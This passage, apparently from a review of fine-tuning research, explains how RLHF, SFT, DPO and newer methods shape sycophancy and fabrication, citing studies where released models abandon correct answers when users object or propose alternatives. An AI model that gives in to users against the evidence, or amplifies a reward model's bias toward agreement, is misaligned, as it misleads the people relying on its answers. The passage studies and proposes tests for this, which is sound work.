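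RLHF can turn a slight preference for agreement into a large increase in how often a model agrees. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement half a point higher than disagreement. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer the agreeing answer only 62% of the time. But with $\beta=0.25$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, so the model agrees 76% of the time. SFT has no such multiplier, so a model that fits its data well agrees with mistaken users about as often as the demonstrators do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training to block any increase in agreement while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one RLHF would have produced.

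Demonstrations can teach flattery too. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of five open models, from pretraining to release, on multiple-choice questions. They distinguish deferring to a claim in the prompt from abandoning an answer when the user objects. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

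The tendency to give in to objections came from training after pretraining. When a correct answer was met with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model gave in most often, and DPO reduced the problem. In the older OLMo 2 family, the problem grew with every training stage. The effect of preference training therefore differs between recipes. Olmo 3 7B resembles OLMo 2, since it also grew more sycophantic after DPO.

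Models switched even more often when the user suggested an alternative answer. For example, released and partly trained models switched 61–100% of the time when the user replied "I think the answer is B". Most abandoned confident answers almost as often as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance with the user rather than a response to evidence. The main tests used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

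### What to expect from the newer methods

These studies of invented facts and flattery cover plain SFT, DPO and complete training pipelines, so one can only infer the effects of newer methods from how they work. DFT gives little weight to improbable tokens, which unfamiliar facts usually contain, so it should train new facts into a model less strongly. That fits its low score on Natural Questions and its advantage over SFT on TruthfulQA. But DFT exaggerates whatever most demonstrators do, so if most of them give in to the user, it could produce a model that always does.

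SPIN could increase fabrication more than SFT does. If the demonstration states a fact the model lacks, and the model's own answer includes a disclaimer of ignorance, SPIN makes that disclaimer less likely. SPIN had the opposite effect in the Southampton example because the demonstration contained the disclaimer.

RAFT trains on the model's own answers, so it introduces no outside facts, but it inherits the reward model's bias toward agreement or false confidence. VAR can introduce outside facts and inherit these biases when it takes answers from other models and weights them with a reward model. The objection test of Yao and colleagues needs only multiple-choice questions and one follow-up message, so developers could check any of these methods for flattery with very little effort.
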